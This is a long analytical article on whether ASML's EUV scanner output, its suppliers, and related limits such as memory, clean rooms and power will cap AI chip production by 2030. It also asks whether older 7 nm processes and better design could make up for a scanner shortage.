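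ASML also has to make more immersion scanners, which chipmakers need for the layers that don't use EUV. It wants to raise its capacity for these machines by 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028. The two increases would take it from about 130 a year to about 220. Fouquet says ASML is arranging its clean rooms across all its products and that the expansion will not reduce the supply of High-NA scanners.

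### Mirrors, light sources and lasers

ZEISS is the sole supplier of the most demanding parts, including the mirrors. Each low-NA scanner needs ten mirrors, so ZEISS would have to make about 1,100 for 110 scanners, compared with 650 for 65. Production is limited by craftsmanship and by the specialised machines that polish, measure and correct the mirrors. ASML has owned 24.9% of ZEISS's semiconductor business since 2017, which helps the two companies plan their investments together.

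ASML's recent experience with immersion scanners shows how long it takes to recover from a low forecast. In 2025, ASML expected demand for these machines to fall and asked ZEISS to prepare for far fewer of them. Demand then rose, and ASML shipped few immersion scanners in the first half of 2026. It accelerated production and now expects to match its 2025 total of about 130, but it had wanted to sell more. A similar mistake with EUV would probably take longer to correct because the optics are harder to make.

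Khaleej Times reports Fouquet as saying that ASML's suppliers, including ZEISS, are not currently the limiting factor. Dassen gave a reason in July, when he said suppliers had already invested heavily in the parts that take longest to produce. Fouquet's claim is plausible for 110 scanners, which is not far above the old target of 90. It is weaker evidence about the output ASML might want after 2028, because suppliers could then need new factories.

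Fouquet's reassurance may also not cover the light source, which ASML makes itself through Cymer. Installed scanners need replacement source parts, which add to the demand from new scanners. If a collector mirror lasts two years, for example, 325 scanners need about 160 new or refurbished collectors a year, more than the 110 that would go into new scanners in 2028. A factory that makes parts for both has to expand as the installed base grows, even when sales of new scanners are flat.

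TRUMPF is the only supplier of the laser amplifiers. Each laser system contains more than 450,000 parts, so TRUMPF itself depends on many suppliers. None of the three companies has publicly identified lasers as a current limit on scanner output. But a shortage at any of the three companies would stop ASML from completing a scanner, because no other company makes a substitute.

### The risk of building too much

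ASML and its suppliers also limit expansion because they fear a bust. Chip demand has repeatedly risen and fallen within a few years, which is less time than it takes to build a factory and recover its cost. Janardan Menon, an analyst at Jefferies, told Reuters that investors are sceptical of the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029, and that limits on financing and electricity could hold back AI investment. If ASML built enough capacity to meet the highest forecasts and demand fell short, it would have idle clean rooms and too little work for its trained staff.

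ASML would gain much less from an extra scanner than AI companies would. At a price of $200 million and ASML's overall gross margin of about 56%, one more low-NA scanner earns it roughly $110 million in gross profit. By the earlier estimate, the same scanner makes possible about $14 billion worth of data-centre capacity each year. AI companies would therefore want ASML to take a bigger risk of overbuilding than it would choose on its own.

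Customers can narrow this gap by taking on some of the risk. ASML now demands large down payments, which Dassen described as "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It also expects higher prices in 2027 and 2028. But it is not yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030, partly because it wants to be sure customers will be ready to use the machines. Dassen added that ASML does not want to sell every machine to the first customers who ask and have none left for those who plan later.

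Chipmakers are cautious for the same reasons. Elon Musk has complained that Samsung, TSMC and Micron will expand only at a rate they are comfortable with, which is much slower than he would like, van Gerven reports. His answer is Terafab, a planned chip factory that Intel has joined. If Terafab or the existing chipmakers expand faster, van Gerven points out, ASML's willingness to expand could become the limit. Chipmakers also need somewhere to put the scanners. At the start of 2026, ASML said its sales for the year would depend mainly on how quickly customers finished their new factories, according to Statementdog.

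### The Eindhoven campus

On 8 September 2026, ASML began building a second major campus in Eindhoven, near its headquarters in Veldhoven. It expects to complete the first phase in 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Until then, any additional capacity has to come from its existing buildings, faster models or upgrades.

The campus will probably have little effect on the supply of AI chips before 2030. After a building is completed, ASML still has to equip the clean rooms and bring in trained staff. Assembling a scanner and installing it at a chip factory then takes months, and finishing the first wafers takes another three months or more. Suppliers would also have to increase their output at the same time, or the new clean rooms would have too few parts.

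ASML plans to update its long-term outlook for investors on 10 June 2027, when it may reveal how much output it expects from the campus. If it makes 85 low-NA scanners in 2027 and 110–122 in each of the following three years, it will have made about 415–450 by the end of 2030. With 325 already in factories and none retired, chipmakers would then have roughly 740–775. Early output from the campus would raise that total, but most of the extra scanners would arrive too late in 2030 to print many chips that year.

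## Will EUV scanners set the ceiling on AI compute by 2030?

In March 2026 Patel estimated that EUV scanners would limit the world to about 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year by the end of the decade. He started with the 250 to 300 scanners already in factories, then added 70 for 2026, 80 for 2027 and a number rising to 100 a year by 2030. That brings the total to about 700. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, they could print

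700 / 3.5 = 200 gigawatts

of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else.

By the same arithmetic, 275 scanners could already print about 79 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Actual output is much lower. Patel expects American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026 and says America has more than 70% of AI data centres, which suggests about 28 gigawatts worldwide. AI therefore uses roughly a third of EUV capacity, while phones, PCs and ordinary servers use most of the rest.

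AI chip output can grow either because ASML supplies more scanners or because AI takes a larger share of the existing ones. AI's share is already growing. Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, as AI companies outbid phone makers for memory. This forecast is hard to reconcile with his claim that almost no phone and PC production is left to convert to AI.

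### Recalculating the ceiling

Patel's total includes scanners that ASML will ship during 2030, most of them too late to print chips that reach data centres that year. Counting only scanners shipped by the end of 2029 is more realistic. ASML's later plans imply a total of about 630, made up of about 325 low-NA scanners in factories at the end of 2026, 85 more in 2027, 110 in 2028 and, if output then stays level, 110 in 2029. Some of the oldest will have left production by then, and the table assumes that 50 will have done so.

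Newer scanners are also faster. Patel's figure of 67.5 wafers an hour, averaged over a year, is 41% of the estimated average rating of 165 for scanners in factories at the end of 2026. The calculation applies the same 41% to later models, which have average ratings of 233 for 2027 shipments, 245 for 2028 and 260 for 2029. However, each wafer will probably need more exposures. Using ASML's forecasts for 2030 raises the passes needed per gigawatt from 2.03 million to 3.04 million.

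The first five rows of the table make these changes one at a time, each building on the row above. The last two combine pessimistic and optimistic assumptions.

| Assumptions for 2030 | EUV passes (millions) | All capacity for AI | 70% for AI | 50% for AI | 30% for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's 700 scanners | 414 | 204 GW | 142 GW | 102 GW | 61 GW |
| 630 scanners, shipped by end of 2029 | 373 | 183 GW | 128 GW | 92 GW | 55 GW |
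| 50 old scanners retired | 343 | 169 GW | 118 GW | 84 GW | 51 GW |
| Faster new models | 440 | 216 GW | 151 GW | 108 GW | 65 GW |
| More exposures per wafer | 440 | 145 GW | 101 GW | 72 GW | 43 GW |
| Pessimistic: scanners reach only 28% of their rating | 301 | 99 GW | 69 GW | 49 GW | 30 GW |
| Optimistic: 50% of rating, 24 extra scanners, no extra exposures | 564 | 277 GW | 194 GW | 139 GW | 83 GW |

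The fifth row is the most plausible. Faster scanners raise the ceiling, but the additional exposures more than cancel the gain, so the total is 145 gigawatts a year instead of 200. If AI took 50% to 70% of EUV capacity, its limit would be about 72 to 101 gigawatts a year, roughly three times the 2026 level.

These figures assume that every gigawatt of data centres needs the same number of wafers. Patel says AI chips now draw about one watt per square millimetre. Doubling that power might raise performance by only 20%, but the same wafers would then supply chips for twice as many gigawatts. So a higher ceiling in gigawatts doesn't always mean much more computing.

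### What AI companies say they want

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt of computing capacity every week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. Patel considers this feasible because it is only about a quarter of his 200-gigawatt ceiling, and he expects OpenAI to have access to about a quarter of the Nvidia Blackwell accelerators deployed in 2026. But he also thinks Google and Anthropic, a rival AI company, will probably each need about as much as OpenAI. Together the three would need about 156 gigawatts a year, which is more than the recalculated ceiling would allow even if phone production stopped.

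Other plans are nearly as large. Musk expects his AI companies to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts running by the end of 2026 and 13 by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). Adding 10 gigawatts in one year would equal about a third of what the world is adding in 2026.

Announced capacity often arrives late, though. Tom's Hardware reports that Stargate, a restructured 10-gigawatt project, will not reach full capacity until the 2030s, and that Meta's 5-gigawatt Hyperion is on a similar timeline. These plans show what AI companies would like to buy if money, buildings and chips were all available, so they are much weaker evidence than a chip order with a deposit.

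### Factories and TSMC's caution

Patel thinks clean rooms are the main constraint on chip production in 2026 and 2027, and that scanners will become the main constraint by 2028 or 2029. Scanners have to be installed in clean rooms, and he says a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months.

Memory makers are short of clean rooms because they stopped building. Prices were low for several years, and they lost money in 2023. They started new factories only after AI demand had pushed prices up, so Patel expects little new space before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a factory in Taiwan from a company that makes older types of chip. Buying an existing building saves construction time but doesn't add to the world's clean-room space.

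TSMC has been slow to expand because it doesn't want to be left with empty factories if AI demand falls. Patel says it prefers to allocate wafers to CPUs before AI accelerators because it regards CPUs as a steadier business. When Google asked for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026. Van Gerven reports that a Broadcom executive called TSMC's capacity a bottleneck in April 2026, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had encouraged TSMC to double its leading-edge capacity over the next decade. That would be an increase of only about 7% a year, while ASML's 2027 shipments alone could add 37% to rated EUV capacity worldwide.

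This caution seems to be fading. In October Fouquet told analysts that ASML's largest customers were securing more long-term commitments from their own customers and expected chip demand to exceed supply through at least 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). They were therefore building factories faster. New clean rooms need more scanners, so relieving the clean-room shortage brings a scanner shortage closer.

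### Memory and packaging

Memory is the clearest shortage in 2026. Patel estimates that the price of a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM rose from $3–4 to about $12, and that memory accounts for about 30% of large technology companies' investment in 2026. Van Gerven reports that in April SK Hynix and Micron expected the shortage to last until 2028 or even 2030.

Memory makers are placing large equipment orders to ease the memory shortage. ASML expects its sales of equipment for memory to grow by about 75% in 2026, and memory makers accounted for 46% of its equipment revenue in the third quarter (Tom's Hardware). These orders compete with TSMC's for EUV scanners, which makes the scanner shortage worse. In the recalculation for 2030, nearly half of the EUV passes needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips are for memory.

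Advanced packaging limited the supply of AI chips more severely a few years ago than it does now. Epoch AI estimates that AI accelerators still used most of TSMC's capacity for its main packaging method in 2025. But Patel argues that packaging factories can expand faster than chip factories because packaging is a simpler process. If he is right, a packaging shortage could delay accelerators for a year or two but is unlikely to set the limit in 2030. A sudden move to much larger packages could make packaging the limit again.

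### Electric power

Patel's figures include only the electricity that servers draw. Cooling and losses add 20–30%, so 101 gigawatts of new chips would need about 120 to 130 gigawatts of supply. Power companies would have to build even more to cover maintenance and peaks in demand.

He argues that power will not be the main limit because data centres can pay for expensive electricity. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and doubling the price of power would add only about ten cents. Three companies make the turbines for the most efficient gas plants, but at least 16 manufacturers sell gas-powered generating equipment, including ship engines and fuel cells. He also thinks batteries could free up to 20% of the American grid's capacity, which sits idle except on the hottest days.

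Electricity supply would still have to grow unusually fast. If America received 70% of 101 gigawatts, its data centres would add about 71 gigawatts a year to a grid that Patel puts at roughly a terawatt, or 7% growth from servers alone. He says the country found it hard to raise electricity growth from zero to 2%. Labour could also run short. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas employed about 5,000 construction workers, so building 100 gigawatts at once in the same way would take more than 400,000. Patel expects factory-built modules to reduce that number.

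His argument shows that AI companies could afford the power, but it is less convincing on whether enough generating equipment, permits and electricians would be available every year. Power looks easier to expand than chip production at around 30 gigawatts a year, but at 100 gigawatts it could well be as tight a limit as scanners.

### Terafab

Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory, is a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX to make and package logic and memory chips on one site in Texas. Its eventual target is a terawatt of AI chips a year, five times Patel's ceiling for the entire industry.

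The terawatt target doesn't match Terafab's reported production plan. 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元* cites a Nikkei report that the project told suppliers it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic. At 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, a year's memory production would be enough for about 49 gigawatts of AI chips, and a year's logic production would be enough for about 59. Reaching a terawatt would take about 20 times as much memory, unless Terafab's chips needed far less memory per gigawatt than Rubin does.

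The same article reports, citing The Information, that Terafab told ASML it might need up to 100 scanners between 2027 and 2030. That would be almost a quarter of the low-NA scanners ASML currently plans to make in those years. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, 100 scanners could print about 29 gigawatts of chips a year, or about 40 if all were current NXE:3800Es. ASML's internal forecasts had included little of this demand because people at the company thought the project was too ambitious. If the orders are real, the shortage will be worse than those forecasts imply.

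Sources disagree about when Terafab will start. Musk told investors in October that suppliers had accelerated deliveries and that the main factory should reach volume production in the second half of 2028, though with "big error bars" (Tom's Hardware). But 聯合新聞網 reports that at least one scanner has slipped from late 2026 to early 2027, and DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk’ın dev çip fabrikası için kritik geri sayım başladı* puts the first delivery in mid-2027.

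DonanımHaber also describes a construction schedule that makes 2028 look unlikely. The first phase of the main factory needs 20 months of building work and 17 months of equipment installation. Excavation began around September 2026, so if the stages run in sequence, the factory would be ready in about October 2029. Chipmakers can install some tools before a building is finished, but they then need time to get a new factory producing good wafers. Intel joined the project in April 2026 and is supplying its 14A process, which partly answers Patel's earlier objection that Musk could not quickly develop a process himself.

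Terafab will probably add few AI chips before 2030, and it could even reduce supply in the meantime. DonanımHaber says that Terafab's first scanner may go unused for months until a smaller research factory is ready. TSMC or SK Hynix could be using the same machine to print AI chips. Terafab would raise the ceiling only if its orders led ASML and its suppliers to make more scanners than they otherwise would.

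### How to tell which shortage matters most

A resource limits output if more of it alone would produce more chips. Its price should rise, buyers should wait longer for it, and other equipment should sit idle for lack of it. Idle equipment is the most direct evidence. If finished clean rooms are empty for lack of scanners, another scanner would help and another building wouldn't. The reverse is true if scanners are idle for lack of buildings.

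Prices are a less reliable sign of scarcity because some suppliers charge less than buyers would pay. Memory makers raise prices quickly in a shortage, but Patel says that TSMC has not, and that ASML has never raised a scanner's price by more than its capabilities improved. Stable prices at those two companies therefore don't mean that wafers or scanners are plentiful. ASML may be changing its approach, since it plans to raise prices in 2027 and 2028.

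Upgrade sales are a better sign of whether scanners are in short supply. ASML's service and upgrade revenue was €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about €400 million more than ASML had forecast, largely because customers bought productivity upgrades (Tom's Hardware). A faster scanner helps mainly where other steps are waiting for it, so some existing factories are probably already short of scanner time.

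Other chipmaking tools are also in short supply. Bloomberg's *ASM Lifts 2027 Outlook as AI Buildout Fuels Demand For Tools* (2026) reports that ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment that is separate from ASML, called its supply chain "stretched" in October. ASM had raised its 2027 sales forecast by about 24% since July, which suggests its production can still grow quickly.

Patel reports that AI companies were signing contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, well above their cost and three years after the chip's heyday began. This shows that computing power is scarce, but a rented H100 comes with memory, a building and electricity, so the price could reflect a shortage of any of them.

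| Possible limit | Strongest evidence | When it is most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rooms | New memory factories not ready until late 2027 or 2028 | 2026–2027 |
| DRAM and HBM | Price of DRAM roughly tripled by March 2026 | 2026–2028 |
| Advanced packaging | Heavy use in 2025, but faster to expand | Until about 2027 |
| EUV scanners | ASML unable to meet demand for 2027 and 2028 | From 2027 or 2028 |
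| Electric power | 7% yearly growth of the American grid needed at 101 GW | Around 2030, if chip output triples |

In late 2026, clean rooms and memory are the tightest limits, but scanners are becoming scarce about a year earlier than Patel predicted. Customers may be exaggerating their needs, as buyers often do in a shortage to secure a place in the queue. The large down payments ASML requires make this expensive for firm orders, but not for the expressions of interest it has received for 2029 and 2030.

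### What compute forecasts assume

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined what limits the amount of computation that can be used to train a single AI model. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be possible by 2030, with electric power as the tightest constraint. It estimated that there would be enough chips for a larger run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, using the equivalent of 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The study named packaging and HBM as the main limits on chip production. The memory shortage of 2026 supports its judgement about HBM.

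Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, assumed that the world's AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. He attributed this to annual growth of 1.65-fold in chip production and 1.35-fold in performance per chip. The forecast ends before scanners were likely to become the main constraint.

If his growth rate of 65% a year continued beyond 2027, AI might reach the EUV limit in 2028. Starting from 28 gigawatts in 2026, AI would need 46 gigawatts in 2027, 76 in 2028, 126 in 2029 and 208 in 2030. On the assumptions in the table's fifth row, but with no retirements before 2030 and exposures rising gradually, 70% of EUV capacity would supply about 59 gigawatts in 2027, 73 in 2028 and 90 in 2029. Scanners for 2028's chips have to ship by about the end of 2027, which fits ASML's warning that it cannot meet demand in 2027.

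Unlike the other two, Patel's forecast starts with the number of scanners. That makes its assumptions easier to check, since ASML publishes its plans and increasing the number of scanners takes years. But the forecast mostly leaves out the possibility that buyers will want fewer chips than the scanners can print.

### From yearly output to training runs

Total computing power would keep growing even if yearly chip production were capped. If data centres held 300 gigawatts of chips and manufacturers added 100 gigawatts a year, the total would grow by 33% in the first year, 25% in the second and 20% in the third, assuming no chips wore out. Computing power would grow faster than this because each year's chips would do more computation per watt than the last.

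An increase from 28 gigawatts in 2026 to 72–101 in 2030 means average growth of 27–38% a year. If performance per watt also improved by a factor of 1.35 a year, the rate Dean assumes for each chip, the chips made in 2030 would provide 9 to 12 times as much computing power as those made in 2026. Growth at Dean's full rate would give about 25 times as much. The scanner limit would therefore cut 2030's new computing power by at least half compared with that trend.

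The size of a training run is

operations = number of accelerators × speed × share of time in useful work × duration

Patel estimates that a Rubin accelerator performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. With 300,000 accelerators per gigawatt doing useful work at 40% of that speed, one gigawatt can perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in a 100-day training run. Epoch AI's run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 39 gigawatts of Rubins, or 12 gigawatts of 2030 chips at the assumed rate of improvement.

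A company that received a quarter of the world's AI chips in 2030 would get 18 to 25 gigawatts of them. It could do the run with about half to two-thirds of those chips and use the rest to serve customers, so scanner supply doesn't rule out Epoch AI's central projection. The larger run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations would take about 52 gigawatts of 2030 chips for the same 100 days, which is as much as Altman wants to add in a year.

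The limit would matter more after 2030. Epoch AI's projection extended a trend in which the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. Suppose the total computing power of the chips made each year grew only 1.8-fold annually. If the largest run used 15% of one year's output, the largest run would need 33% the next year, 74% the year after, and more than the world produced in the third year. Companies could postpone that point by running older chips alongside new ones or training for longer, but the largest runs would eventually have to grow more slowly.

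### If demand falls short first

The strongest reason to doubt that scanners will be the limit is the cost of building all the compute they could supply. At Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, his 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion a year. Even 72 to 101 gigawatts would cost $3.6–5.1 trillion, compared with roughly $1 trillion of investment across the AI supply chain in 2026. OpenAI had just raised $110 billion when he spoke, enough to build a little over two gigawatts.

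Customers would also have to pay for the added capacity. Patel puts the cost of renting a gigawatt at $10–13 billion a year. If yearly additions rose steadily from 28 gigawatts to the 2030 limit, data centres would add about 240 to 290 gigawatts over the five years, and renting that capacity would cost $2.4–3.8 trillion a year. AI companies could earn that much only if AI took over a large part of the work people are now paid to do. Costs per gigawatt may fall, but chips are unlikely to become cheap while they are in short supply.

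In the second half of 2025, investors worried that OpenAI could not pay for the computing capacity it had ordered, and the shares of its suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave fell. Patel says those worries eased after OpenAI raised more money. The new funding shows that investors are willing to wait for profits, which may still not come.

Shares in AI and chip companies fell again in October 2026, before the American midterm elections. ASML's shares fell 11.5% that month despite record results, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site. A one-month fall is weak evidence about chip orders for 2030. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, was more optimistic. In November he saw no sign of a correction and raised his forecasts for spending on chipmaking equipment in 2026 to 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft ASML auf 'Outperform'* (2026).

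Rasgon's forecast and ASML's announced capacity plans both end in 2028. Firm orders are fewest for the years in which AI spending would need to reach several trillion dollars. ASML misjudged such a period in its 2022 expansion plan. If AI companies kept buying about 28 gigawatts of chips a year, they would need only a fifth of the EUV capacity expected in 2030. Demand would have to roughly triple from its 2026 level for scanners to be the limit in 2030.

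## How much AI compute could come from older processes and better design?

If AI companies want more chips than EUV scanners can print, they can order chips on older processes, such as TSMC's original 7 nm process, which uses only DUV. They can also try to get more computing from each EUV pass. How much either would help depends on how much of the progress in AI chips came from finer features and how much from better design.

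### From the A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm accelerator from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that Rubin is made on N3P, a 3 nm process. Rubin performs up to 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 160 times the A100's figure, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they count operations at different precisions.

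The table splits the gain into factors that multiply to the total. The 16-bit speeds, 2,000 trillion operations per second for Blackwell and 5,000 trillion for Rubin, are Patel's round numbers. Blackwell's 4-bit speed of 10,000 trillion comes from SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). The clock speeds of the two newer chips come from a less reliable source, *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, which is an individual's post on the Korean site valley.town.

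| Source of the gain | A100 to Blackwell | Blackwell to Rubin | A100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compute dies instead of one | 2.0× | 1.0× | 2.0× |
| More transistors per die | 1.9× | 1.6× | 3.1× |
| Faster clock | 1.35× | 1.25× | 1.7× |
| More 16-bit arithmetic per transistor and clock cycle | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| Extra speed from 4-bit numbers | 5× | 2× | 10× |
| Total | 32× | 5× | 160× |

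All three chips use dies close to the largest a scanner can print, so the extra transistors per die come from finer features. Finer features also explain part of the increase in clock speed. Even if they explained the whole increase in clock speed, finer features would account for a factor of only about 5 out of 160. The true factor is probably a little lower, because Rubin's transistor count seems to include small separate chips that handle communication.

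Number formats contributed the most. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives 282 µm² for an 8-bit multiplier and 3,495 µm² for a 32-bit one on an old 45 nm process. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that in practice, halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Going from 16 bits to 4 would then give a factor of 4. Rubin reaches 10 because Nvidia designed it mainly for short formats, and because the figure of 50,000 trillion operations per second applies to running models. For training them, Wccftech gives 35,000 trillion, which lowers the factor to 7.

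Four bits can represent only 16 values. One way to keep a model accurate with so few values, according to Nvidia's chief scientist Dally, is to give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor. But little further progress can come from using fewer bits, since two-bit numbers would have only four values. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed alone doubled every 1.43 years, and that estimates that mix number formats show progress nearly twice as fast.

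Dally has published his own breakdown of a thousandfold gain in Nvidia's chips between 2012 and 2023. He attributes a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to skipping zeros and only 2.5 to the move from 28 nm to 5 nm. Complex instructions help because they do more arithmetic for the same overhead. Fetching and decoding any instruction uses about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiply-and-add uses just 1.5, so almost all the energy goes to overhead. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices has the same overhead but uses about 110 picojoules for arithmetic.

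Dally's figure of 2.5 probably understates the contribution of finer features. The matrix units behind those complex instructions need many transistors, and Nvidia fitted about eight times as many transistors into each square millimetre in 2022 as in 2012.

### What each new process adds

TSMC advertises each process by comparing it with the previous one. The figures for A14 come from TSMC and SemiWiki, and those for A13 come from TSMC (2026).

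| Step | Density | Power saved at the same speed | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm to 5 nm | 1.8× (logic only) | 30% | 2020 |
| 5 nm to 3 nm (N3E) | 1.6× (logic only) | About 30% | 2023 |
| 3 nm to 2 nm | At least 1.15× (whole chip) | 25–30% | 2025 |
| 2 nm to A14 | Over 1.2× (logic only) | 25–30% | 2028 |
| A14 to A13 | 1.06× (whole chip) | No figure given | 2029 |

Newer processes have brought smaller gains in density but similar power savings. Two more power reductions of 25–30% would let an A14 chip do 1.8 to 2 times as much work per watt as a 3 nm chip, or about 12–15% more each year from 2023 to 2028. The 35% annual growth used earlier to project the computing power of chips in 2030 would therefore have to come mostly from design.

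In 2028, customers who don't want to redesign their chips for A14 will have a cheaper option called N2U. This refinement of the 2 nm process uses 8–10% less power but is only 2–3% denser.

Whole chips shrink less than their logic because their memory has almost stopped shrinking. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum post, estimates that TSMC's 3 nm process made the densest chips only about 35% denser, and attributes much of the shortfall to SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor. An SRAM cell takes up about 0.027 µm² at 7 nm and 0.021 µm² at 5 nm, and still takes up 0.021 µm² in N3E, a version of the 3 nm process.

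An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of four transistors and uses two more to read and write it. The loop is reliable only if its transistors are closely matched. Smaller transistors vary more, because a rough edge or a few misplaced atoms make up a larger part of each one. A processor has hundreds of millions of cells or more, so even very rare mismatches cause failures. Logic designers have also saved space by building transistors with fewer fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry the current. The densest SRAM cells already had only one fin per transistor, so designers could not shrink them this way.

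Suppose logic fills 50% of a chip, SRAM 30%, and circuits that barely shrink, such as external connections, the other 20%. If only the logic becomes 1.6 times denser, the chip's new area is

0.5 / 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.81

of the old one, for an overall density gain of 1.23. An AI chip designer can do better by devoting more of the die to arithmetic, or by moving memory and connections to separate dies on an older process.

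### The case for 7 nm

In a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether chipmakers could get around an EUV shortage by returning to 7 nm. He pointed out that 16-bit speed had risen only about threefold between Nvidia's A100 and its B100, a Blackwell chip, and that some of the gain came from better design. He supposed that the industry has about as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm capacity, perhaps 150,000 wafers a month. He suggested that this capacity might add 50 or 100 gigawatts, even if each wafer did half as much computing.

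Patel replied that this could happen if computing power became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity. But he thinks it unlikely, because comparing chips only by arithmetic speed understates the loss in performance. Less powerful chips have to pass more data to one another, and data moves slowest between racks, at about 100 gigabytes a second. Differences in memory bandwidth widen the gap further.

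As an example, he compared Blackwell with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. When the two run the DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 models at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second, Blackwell delivers about 20 times as much output, though its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

However, Hopper and Blackwell both use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, as Patel said, so finer features can't explain the gap. If anything, the example supports the interviewer's point, because it shows how much engineers can gain without a new process. They could build some of the same improvements into a new 7 nm chip, as Patel acknowledged.

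Networking between chips explains much of the gap. SemiAnalysis reports that a network linking 72 Blackwell accelerators in one rack roughly tripled the peak output of Kimi K2.5, from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens a second per accelerator.

The size of the gap also depends on the model and on how fast each user receives text. SemiAnalysis measured a gap of up to 55 times between the H100 and a Blackwell rack at 75 tokens a second per user. Nvidia reports a 15-fold gain over the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory, for DeepSeek-R1, but only a little over 4-fold for Llama 3.3 70B, a model small enough to run on very few chips. At 100 tokens a second per user, a system has 10 milliseconds to produce each token, and a small group of chips can do that only by serving few users at once. The older system's output per chip falls towards zero near its top speed, so the ratio can become almost arbitrarily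 large.

### A modern design at 7 nm

A fairer test is to keep the design and change only the process. Suppose Nvidia remade one of Rubin's two compute dies at 7 nm, with the same area and the same number formats. According to *Defying Moore*, a study of how much AI chips gain from finer features, a circuit takes up 2.9 times as much area at 7 nm as at 3 nm, and its transistors take 1.6 times as long to switch. The table uses the earlier estimate of 39 good dies per wafer for both processes.

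| | 3 nm | 7 nm, same clock | 7 nm, slower clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second per die | 2,500 trillion | 875 trillion | 530 trillion |
| 16-bit operations a second per wafer | 98 quadrillion | 34 quadrillion | 21 quadrillion |
| Wafers needed for the same arithmetic | 1 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

The last column is more realistic, because running 7 nm transistors at Rubin's clock speed would take a higher voltage and much more power. Its factor of 4.7 is close to the upper limit of about 5 from comparing the A100 with Rubin. Even so, the remade die would be 1.7 times as fast as an A100 at 16-bit arithmetic, and much faster still with 4-bit numbers.

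The 7 nm die would use about twice as much energy per operation as a 3 nm die, because TSMC's power savings of about 30% from 7 nm to 5 nm and again from 5 nm to 3 nm leave 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. *Defying Moore* estimates 1.4 times as much because it assumes no power saving between 5 nm and 3 nm. A gigawatt of 7 nm chips would therefore do 50–70% as much arithmetic as a gigawatt of Rubins. This would matter most if electricity were as scarce as scanners.

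Real workloads lose less than these arithmetic figures suggest, because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory. *Defying Moore* divides the running time of a large language model into 64% arithmetic, 26% limited by memory bandwidth and 10% limited by other delays. Its formula for the gain from a finer process is

speedup = 1 / (0.26 + 0.64 / a + 0.10 / d)

where *a* is the speedup of the arithmetic and *d* the speedup of the parts limited by other delays. The 0.26 stays the same because memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the process. From 12 nm to 3 nm, *a* is 14.5 and *d* is about 2.6, so the chip becomes 2.9 times as fast. The same formula gives 2.0 for 12 nm to 7 nm. Dividing one by the other leaves a gain of only 1.45 from 7 nm to 3 nm.

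That figure is probably too low for today's largest models. The study models one machine at a time, which leaves out the communication between chips that Patel emphasises. It also uses the same memory bandwidth for the 7 nm chip as for the 3 nm one. Nvidia gives Rubin's bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second, while the A100 had about 2. A new 7 nm chip would need circuits that can drive HBM4, or separate small chips to do it. A plausible loss is between 1.45 and 5 times, plus any further loss from the extra communication.

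Using 7 nm accelerators would also save only a small share of EUV capacity, because their memory still needs EUV. Moving the 16,000 accelerator wafers in a gigawatt to 7 nm would save 320,000 EUV passes, or 16% of the total. But in *Defying Moore*'s comparison, every die has a full set of memory, so using 1.45 times as many dies raises the amount of HBM by the same factor. By the earlier estimates, that adds 43,000 DRAM wafers and about 216,000 EUV passes, which cancels two-thirds of the saving. For work limited by arithmetic, designers could spread the same memory over more dies and keep the whole saving.

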